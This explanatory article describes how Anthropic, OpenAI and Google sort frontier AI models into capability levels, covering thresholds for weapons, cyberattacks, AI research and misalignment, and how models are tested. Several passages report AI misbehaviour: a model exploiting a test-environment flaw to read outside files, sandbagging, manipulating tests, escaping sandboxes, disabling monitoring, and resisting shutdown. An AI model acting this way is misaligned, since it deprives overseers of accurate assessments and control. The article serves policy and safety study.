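# Classifying AI systems by capability level for safety purposes

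## What a capability level is

Developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, sort them by what they can do and apply stricter safeguards to the more capable ones. Each group is a capability level. The line between two levels is a capability threshold, a stated ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. The practice began in 2023 as a voluntary policy at Anthropic, and about a dozen developers now have a version of it. It deals with severe harms, such as mass-casualty weapons or an AI that escapes its developer's control.

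### One model, one threshold

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that came with the release, the company judged that the model could give real help to someone with basic technical training who set out to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Its label for that ability is CB-1. Because of it, Anthropic runs filters that scan conversations in real time and block dangerous ones, limits who may use the model without them, pays outsiders to look for ways around them, and guards the model's weights against theft. (The weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model.)

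Later in the document, it becomes clear that "found able" means something closer to "not safely ruled out". Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passes the threshold, and that it "conservatively treated" earlier, weaker models as having passed. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company regards anything above 0.80 as notable. From results like these, Anthropic concludes that the model's abilities "may cross" the threshold.

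Fable and Mythos are the same model, with identical weights. Fable is available to the general public behind filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available to vetted people and organisations with looser filters. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The case shows why it is useful to distinguish the model from the system. The model is the weights. The system is the model together with its filters, tools and permissions, and the deployment context is everything around a model in use, including the users and the people who monitor them. A capability threshold applies to the model, so Fable and Mythos are at the same level, even though an unvetted user can do much less harm with Fable.

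Capability, which is what a model is able to do, also differs from propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may know a great deal about it. If it refuses questions on a test of knowledge, it scores no better than a model that cannot answer them. Anthropic therefore ran several of the CB-1 tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse.

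A capability level reflects what a model could do, even if it refuses in practice. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the early policies, gives two reasons for this in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Users can "jailbreak" a model by finding patterns of dialogue that get it to break its own rules, and anyone who obtains the weights can train the refusals away. Both routes belong to a threat model, a specified path by which a model could lead to harm, including the actor, the steps and the damage. For CB-1, the actor is a person or group with, say, an undergraduate science degree, the steps run from obtaining or making the agent to releasing it, and the damage is catastrophic. The safeguards in the case follow from this path. Filters guard against jailbreaks, and security guards against theft of the weights. Filters alone would achieve little,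 because a thief would run the stolen copy without them.

The threshold depends on the actor. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a well-funded team that wants a new kind of weapon and would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 cannot substitute for such a specialist. A model therefore has a separate level for each threat model, so "capability level" is a poor term for general intelligence.

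### Four ways to sort AI

Capability is only one basis for sorting, and public discussion often runs it together with three others.

The oldest way to classify AI systems is by their use. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets strict requirements for software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in a medical device, however simple the software is.

AI systems can also be classified by size, usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A regulator can count operations without having to predict what the model might do. But the count is only a proxy for capability, and a fixed threshold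 can become outdated. Anthropic acknowledges that the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

AI systems can also be sorted into risk tiers by expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, after accounting for safeguards and circumstances. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) describe these tiers as a way to set in advance the responses to a system of a given risk, and complain that organisations have defined them in different and sometimes incompatible ways.

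The table places two systems on each basis: Claude Fable 5.1, and an imagined small program that does nothing but rank job applicants.

| Basis | What counts | Claude Fable 5.1 | Small applicant-ranking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The purpose it serves | Strict category if an employer screens applicants with it, light if a cook plans menus with it | Strict category |
| Size | Computation used in training | Almost certainly above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Far below |
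| Capability | What the model can do, threat by threat | Treated as past CB-1, below CB-2 | Below every threshold |
| Expected harm | Likelihood and severity, after safeguards | Catastrophic chemical or biological risk "low, but still not negligible", in Anthropic's judgment | No catastrophic risk; perhaps a good deal of unfairness to applicants |

The rows can change independently. If Anthropic published Fable's weights tomorrow, the model's uses, size and capabilities would stay the same, but the expected harm would rise sharply. A better filter would lower the expected harm without changing the capability level. That stability is much of the appeal for developers. A general-purpose model has no single use to classify, and estimating expected harm requires facts about attackers that nobody has. Developers can at least test capability before release.

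### Biosafety levels and the if-then commitment

A classification becomes a safety policy when a developer attaches a conditional promise to it. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about whether or when dangerous models will arrive can accept the same promise. Someone who expects them next year foresees real protection soon, while someone who never expects them foresees paying for little more than some tests. The promise also gives test designers a definite target and lets a company plan its security work backwards from the date it expects to reach X.

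The template for capability levels came from microbiology. American laboratories that handle infectious agents work at one of four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, each of which adds working practices, containment equipment and building requirements to the one below. The Centers for Disease Control and the National Institutes of Health jointly publish the governing manual, which first appeared in 1984, as Potts notes in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, a biosafety level is the conclusion of a risk assessment, and the same organism may call for different levels depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration. Microbes themselves are ranked by risk group, and St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* cautions that the two scales are correlated but not equivalent.

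Anthropic (2023) said it based version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September 2023, "loosely" on this idea. It credited the underlying framework to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. ASL-1 covered systems that plainly pose no such risk, such as one that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, which might provide some weapons information that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allow, or that showed early signs of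 operating on their own. Each level required measures for storing the model's weights and for releasing the model, and Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to comply. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive described each level as having "an if-then structure" (Amodei, 2023).

Biology laboratories classify the danger of a microbe separately from the precautions used to contain it, but Anthropic's borrowed term, AI Safety Level (ASL), at first covered both. A footnote in the 2023 policy defined "ASL-3" primarily as a set of safety measures but also allowed the phrase "ASL-3 model" for convenience. In October 2024, Anthropic reserved the term for safeguards and gave capability thresholds a separate name. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, uses ASLs only to describe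 protections already in force. For more capable future models, the company sets out the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

The other mismatch is harder to fix. People have already studied the pathogens that require BSL-4, but the higher ASLs were for models that nobody had built. In 2023 Anthropic therefore defined only the first three levels, the first of which was for harmless models, and promised to define the fourth when models got closer to it. Amodei told the summit that progress in general was predictable but that when a particular skill would appear was not. He asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously acquire some dangerous power.

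Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It reported that the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some proxy tasks for weapons work. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed the higher standard. Anthropic applied it anyway because its rules required it for any model that the company could not show to be sufficiently far below the threshold. The protections included filters and more than a hundred security controls. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. The weight files are so large that a slow connection gives defenders time to notice a theft.

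OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, according to Anthropic (2026), and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted eleven imitators in all by March 2026. The frameworks have since influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. They differ in how closely they tie safeguards to capability levels. In 2024, according to Karnofsky's comparison in the Carnegie Endowment primer, OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular safeguards to particular levels, while Google DeepMind chose its safeguards case by case.

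The word "must" needs some care here, because a company makes these commitments mostly to itself. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause, arguing that a careful developer that stops alone leaves AI development to careless ones. It still commits to the filters and weight security that apply at CB-1, whatever its competitors do, but stronger measures for later thresholds are now largely recommendations to the whole industry. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance, because they preferred candour to a promise the company would not keep. They also relay Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since doing so would bring heavy burdens or even a halt. Any developer that both decides whether it has reached a threshold and has to carry out the measures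 that follow has a reason to interpret its test results leniently.

### Ladders that trigger nothing

Some scales of AI capability carry no safeguards. The best known comes from *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which ranks systems by how they compare with people. "Competent" means at least the median of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. The scale also separates narrow systems from general ones, and the paper rated the chatbots of 2023 "emerging", the lowest general level above zero. The scale was meant to measure progress. The paper discusses the risks of giving AI more autonomy, but it doesn't require anyone to act when a system reaches a higher level. Safety thresholds, by contrast, cover only abilities that figure in some threat model, and skill at chess doesn't figure in any. *Levels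 of AGI* therefore rated the chess program Stockfish superhuman, the top grade for narrow systems, while Anthropic's first policy, from the same autumn, used a chess-playing system as its stock example of the bottom level.

### The two claims behind the practice

Classifying AI systems by capability makes sense as a safety measure only if more capable models are dangerous in a way that ordinary quality control would miss. Two claims support the view that they are.

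As capability rises, the harm that matters most shifts from malfunction to harm done by a system that works well. In biological tests of Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, experts found scaling errors of an order of magnitude and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Such errors would be dangerous in a hospital assistant, but they limit the harm a weapons adviser can do. Anthropic lists the model's tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch among its reasons for placing it below CB-2. Fixing these errors makes the model a better product and also moves it up the scale. This claim fits misuse better than it fits the other source of catastrophe that Anthropic named in 2023, autonomous models that act against their designers' intentions, because such a model is competent but has also, in an obvious sense, malfunctioned.

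The second claim is that a highly capable model can influence the setting in which people test and use it. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat windows. Anthropic observes that they now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. One threshold in its current policy covers models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can always keep this risk low, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". The direct evidence from Mythos 5.1 is modest. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, but Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The company's monitoring of internal use found no cases of sandbagging,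 in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test. Microbiologists have never faced this problem, since no pathogen behaves differently because someone is assessing it. A model that could do so would have some influence over the capability level its developer assigns it.

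## The thresholds used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Developers base every capability threshold on a harm they want to prevent. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says it identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A small group with some laboratory training that wants to release a known pathogen might get its ideas from textbooks and then fail to grow the organism. More ideas from a model would not solve that problem. To complete all five stages, the group would need a model that could diagnose the failed culture and help at each later stage where the group would otherwise get stuck.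 The threshold should be set at the least help that would let the group finish. A well-funded laboratory trying to design a new pathogen gets stuck at different points, so it needs a separate threshold.

A threshold set this way marks a necessary condition for harm. Google considers a model that reaches none of its thresholds acceptable to develop and release, because such a model should lack the abilities that severe harm would require. A model that reaches a threshold has one of those abilities, but whether anyone comes to harm still depends on the safeguards and on who tries to misuse it. The method can also miss risks, because it sets thresholds only for paths to harm that someone has thought of.

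Developers have to decide how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Google gives no figure. Anthropic used figures similar to OpenAI's in 2023, but now refers more loosely to existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

Developers also have to decide what to compare a model's help with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. For its threshold on new kinds of weapon, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023. The fixed dates matter because each model might add only a little to the one before it. If developers compared each model only with its predecessor, none might ever reach the threshold, however much the models had improved in total.

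### Google's critical and tracked levels

Google first published its framework in May 2024 and issued version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. There are five. Three concern misuse:

- CBRN uplift level 1 covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
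- Cyber uplift level 1 covers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".
- Harmful manipulation level 1, which Google calls exploratory, covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high.

The other two concern machine learning research and development (ML R&D):

- ML R&D acceleration level 1 applies when people have used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate.
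- ML R&D automation level 1 applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

All five names end in "level 1", but Google has not defined a level 2 for any of them. The acceleration threshold describes something that has already happened, while the other four describe what a model could do.

Version 3.1 introduced a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. One TCL covers the same weapons as the CBRN threshold. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and learn about its setting.

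Before Google releases a model that has reached a TCL, the model has to pass a residual risk assessment, which estimates the danger left after safeguards. At a CCL, Google adds a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the misuse thresholds, Google requires this review only before release outside the company. For ML R&D and misalignment, Google also requires it before risky internal uses, such as having a model build the company's security infrastructure.

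Google tests its models at intervals, so a model could cross a CCL between tests. To guard against this, Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, usually centred on safeguards. If Google decides that the CCL is still distant and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead.

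Google also recommends a level of security for the model's weights at each CCL. It bases the levels on a scale by RAND, an American research organisation, where higher levels protect against stronger attackers. Google recommends level 3 for ML R&D acceleration and level 4 for automation. For the three misuse thresholds it recommends "2+", a level of Google's own that adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. The added protections may include background checks, round-the-clock incident response and a search of the training data for signs of tampering.

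Google weighs these levels against how much they could slow innovation. It accepts that states may want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. A thief who took a model able to automate AI research could use it to build much stronger ones, so Google recommends level 4 for such a model despite the effect on innovation. On weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. That argument is weaker if a more skilled thief takes the weights and publishes them, and Google lists a leak among the dangers.

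The levels are recommendations. Google may apply less security than recommended if it judges its existing security adequate or decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI begins by deciding which dangers deserve a threshold. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, a capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

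1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, as OpenAI defines it.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, with those resources or at that cost, using the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can stop it from following.

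Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria for a threshold: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear weapons do not, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and OpenAI cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Persuasion, which an earlier version of the framework tracked, also falls outside the criteria. A serious danger may therefore lack a threshold because it unfolds slowly or is hard to test for.

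OpenAI places some of the remaining dangers in five Research Categories, which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. The others are sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI lists a potential response for each category. If a model sandbags, for instance, OpenAI would find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

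OpenAI sets two thresholds for each Tracked Category. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical when it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". In 2025, OpenAI dropped two lower grades, "low" and "medium", because it had not used them in its work.

In cybersecurity, a High model removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

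In self-improvement, High means that the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, by the standards of 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI's early sign of this is a superhuman research-scientist agent. Its late sign is an improvement as large as that from o1 to its successor o3, made in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months.

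OpenAI's required safeguards differ between categories, even at the same grade. High capability in self-improvement requires only security controls. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. For cybersecurity, it must add safeguards against misalignment when it uses the model widely inside the company, because a model that can break into well-defended systems might also escape the company's sandboxes or disable its monitoring.

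In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, found the new version clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together, but was worried by the wording of the thresholds. A model must automate something to reach High capability in cybersecurity, yet it could make human hackers far more effective well before that. Stein-Perlman also objected that OpenAI's standard for High safeguards, that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, could apply to any dangerous capability. This objection seems right, because engineers can't use such a general standard to decide when they have added enough protections.

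OpenAI requires safeguards for models at the Critical level during development as well as before release, but it has not yet specified what they are. Under its framework, it must halt further development of such models until it does. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and to bring together its monitoring, alignment work and security. The update came late, when OpenAI already had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face,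 a company that hosts AI models. Axios added that most of the framework dated from 2023, although version 2 had reworked its categories and thresholds.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for the safety documents it wants before training runs. Version 3 of the existing framework does not appear to have come out by early December, so the April 2025 definitions still apply.

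OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, which sets risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It is meant to show how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and contains four thresholds. CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. The other two concern misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks, although Anthropic filters some cybersecurity work out of the public version of its model.

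The misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. A system reaches it when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. A threshold normally applies to the model alone, but this one depends largely on what people let the system do. The same model could be below the threshold in a chat window and above it in an AI company's research department. Anthropic labels the column in its table "Capability or usage threshold", which covers this case.

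For this threshold, the company mainly promises to report on the risk. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that describes its systems' capabilities and tendencies, how it monitors them and how much risk remains. Its recommendations to the industry go further and include code review, restricted access for models and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive.

Anthropic's research threshold covers AI that could take over all the work of big, leading research groups, or make that work very much faster, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of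 automation, in a way that looks likely to speed it up further.

Anthropic measures progress by multiplication, so doubling the pace means squaring a normal year's gain. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power, and better algorithms make each unit three times as useful. Together these give a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain, which at double the pace would happen in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this, since twice the effort need not produce twice the progress.

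In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI's contribution exactly offset a slowdown in progress from other sources. Progress would then be much faster than it would have been without AI, but its overall pace would stay the same, and Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. It concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

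OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical self-improvement is a fivefold speed-up in AI development, while Google's threshold requires only a substantial one. The same acceleration could therefore put a model above Google's and Anthropic's thresholds but below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

### How the AI Safety Levels changed

Anthropic's current list of thresholds is very different from the numbered levels it used in 2023. At that time, an AI Safety Level (ASL) could mean either a class of model or the safeguards that went with it, and Anthropic has since narrowed the term twice.

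In October 2024, Anthropic restricted the term "AI Safety Level" to safeguards. It wanted to match protections to particular abilities, whereas the older scheme had applied them to broad categories of model.

Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stricter safeguards. By 2024 Anthropic believed that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protections, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation.

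In March 2025 Anthropic gave up its promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had built models at the level below because, it said, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A single scale works only if abilities develop together, so that a model with level 4 biology skills also has level 4 research skills. But a model could be good enough at programming to speed up AI research and still be mediocre at virology. If one number covered both skills, Anthropic would have to rate the model too low in one field or too high in the other. In the same update, Anthropic split the threshold for AI research in two and added one for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, so the number of thresholds was growing at a different rate in each field. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to reconsider the whole list whenever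 it upgrades its safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed ASLs a second time, limiting them to protections already in place. For future models, it replaced lists of controls, which it had found "overly rigid", with arguments for safety. At CB-1, for example, the developer can choose its own methods but should be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights.

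Anthropic's revision of its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 shows both the case for this change and the reason to be wary of it. In the month that it first applied the ASL-3 protections, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It explained that the weapons threat depended on many people getting unfiltered access, which a jailbreak was more likely to provide than a theft. The argument is reasonable, and a list drawn up in advance could easily miss it, but the timing was also convenient for Anthropic. Because the company had written down which attackers the standard covered, outsiders could at least see which ones it had removed.

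A general requirement for a strong argument is harder to check than a specific rule. Anyone with access can find out whether two people must approve each use of the weights, but judging an argument's strength takes expertise and some independence. Anthropic recognises that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

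All three companies have described dangerous future models in more detail than the safeguards those models will need. Google may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific safeguards, because it cannot always anticipate which will be appropriate. OpenAI had no safeguards standard for its Critical threshold when it wrote that threshold.

### The three schemes compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
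|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; revision announced August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Structure | Four separate thresholds | High and Critical in each of three categories | Five CCLs and two lower TCLs |
| Chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: known weapons, people with basic training. CB-2: new weapons, well-resourced teams | High: novices create known threats. Critical: experts create new ones, or the model completes the work alone | CCL: uplift that adds severe expected harm. TCL: significant harm. Both also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
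| Cyberattacks | None | High: removes limits on the scale of attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or devises new attacks | CCL: uplift that adds severe expected harm |
| AI research | Replaces all research staff, or progress doubles its pace | High: a skilled assistant for every researcher. Critical: full automation | CCLs: substantial acceleration; automation of any AI research team |
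| Misalignment | Systems with enough access and ability for catastrophic sabotage | Research Categories only; High cyber capability triggers safeguards | TCL for stealth and situational awareness |
| Manipulation | None | None since 2025 | Exploratory CCL |
| Safeguards for the top thresholds | Company plans, plus an argument for safety recommended to the whole industry | Halt development until OpenAI has specified them | Recommended security level and a safety case |

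Google and OpenAI use "critical" for different levels of capability, so a headline announcing that a model has reached a "critical" level can mislead. Google's "Critical Capability Level" (CCL) for weapons covers actors with low to medium resources and is closer to OpenAI's "High" than to its "Critical".

Under all three frameworks, the safeguards that follow from a threshold can also depend on what other companies have done. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another company has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the reduction publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google may count other companies' weaker safeguards when it assesses how much risk its own release would add, and its framework lists no such conditions.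 If an argument about competitors plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report.

### Biological and chemical weapons across the three schemes

All three companies have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and the lower ones cover many of the same people. Anthropic's CB-1 covers people with basic technical training. OpenAI's High threshold covers "novices", which OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google classifies people by resources instead of training, and the two don't always match. For example, a rich sect with no biologists is a group of novices with plenty of resources, while a doctoral student working alone has expertise and very little money.

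The thresholds also differ in how far toward an attack the model's help must extend. OpenAI's is met if the model enables novices to create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's also covers deploying the weapon, which must be potentially catastrophic. Google's requires that uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using the model, add expected harm at a severe scale in Google's reference scenarios. To apply that definition, Google needs rough estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, which a laboratory test of the model can't provide.

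None of the definitions specifies how many people the model has to help. Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon, or all of them. Among a million novices, that would be anywhere from a hundred to a million potential attackers. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" doesn't specify a number either.

The lower thresholds lead to broadly similar safeguards. Anthropic applies its ASL-3 filters, access controls and weight security. OpenAI requires security controls during development and protection against misuse before release. It may argue that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them in time, or that it gives access only to people it can trust. Google recommends security level 2+ and requires a safety case before general release. Its TCL triggers a lighter review, without a safety case,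 for weapons help that could cause significant but not severe harm.

The schemes differ more over new weapons. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model crosses it if it can replace a specialist with expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have, in work on a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires only that the model enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model that could help one of those few hundred specialists design a new pathogen, but could not replace that person, would be Critical at OpenAI and below CB-2 at Anthropic.

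A model can also meet OpenAI's Critical threshold without helping to create a new weapon. It does so if people can connect it to laboratory equipment and it can then complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated agent without human intervention. Under Anthropic's policy, a known agent falls under CB-1, however little the humans contribute.

Google has no higher threshold for new weapons. A model that could design one would come under the same CCL as a model that helps amateurs with a known one, provided it gave enough help to actors with low or medium resources. If a model crossed CB-2, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. If a model crossed OpenAI's higher threshold, the company would stop development under its rule as written in 2025.

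## How a model is assigned to a level

A threshold such as CB-1 concerns what would happen if a novice used a model to try to make a weapon. Developers cannot run that experiment, so they use substitutes, which range from quizzes that a computer grades in minutes to laboratory trials that last for months. Someone at the company then has to decide whether the results mean that the model has reached the threshold.

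The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of current practice from an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, describes three approaches. The one that takes the least work is to compare the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model already judged safe to release, the developer can stop there. Otherwise, the developer can test for a bottleneck, an ability that experts believe would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory skill. If it isn't clear that a bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate the threat by having people attempt many of the steps in a harmless equivalent, some with the model and some without, and comparing how many succeed. Developers may use all three approaches at once.

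### Automated tests and elicitation

Most testing starts with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. To test Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic used questions about biological weapons, virology problems with images, short exercises in computational biology, and a test of whether the model could get DNA orders past the screening meant to catch dangerous ones.

A low score on such a test can be more conclusive than a high one. A model that can't work out why a cell culture died can't help a novice with that problem. If every route to the weapon requires diagnosing such failures, the developer can rule the capability out. A model that gives the right explanation removes only one obstacle, because the novice still has to describe the problem accurately, understand the reply, obtain the materials and do the work by hand.

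A low score is evidence that a model can't do a real task only if the task requires the ability that the test measures and the model did its best. A model may score badly because it refused to answer, because the wording of the question confused it, or because it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). High scores can mislead too, since the answers may have been in the training data. To avoid this problem, OpenAI based one of its newer tests on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The test asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis.

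Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to perform as well as it can. They show it worked examples, ask it to reason step by step, connect it to tools, and give it more computation or more attempts at each question. All of these can raise a score without changing the model's weights. Testers who skip them may conclude that a model is below a capability threshold when an attacker could later get it to perform above that threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and "best-of-N", in which the tester takes several answers and keeps the best. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated capabilities was low.

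Anthropic's first policy set a figure of 1% of compute for this work. In 2024, the company replaced that figure with a requirement to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The newer rule fits the threat model better, though testers now have to guess how hard an attacker would try.

### Experts and novices

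In expert red-teaming, specialists pose as attackers, ask the model for help with a harmful plan and judge whether the advice would work. They can catch errors that a benchmark would miss, such as the order-of-magnitude mistakes experts found in Mythos 5.1's answers. But a virologist knows which questions to ask and which answers to distrust, so the test may draw out much more information than a beginner could get from the model.

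Researchers run uplift trials to find out how much a model can help beginners. They randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results. Two such studies appeared in February 2026, and their results support different conclusions.

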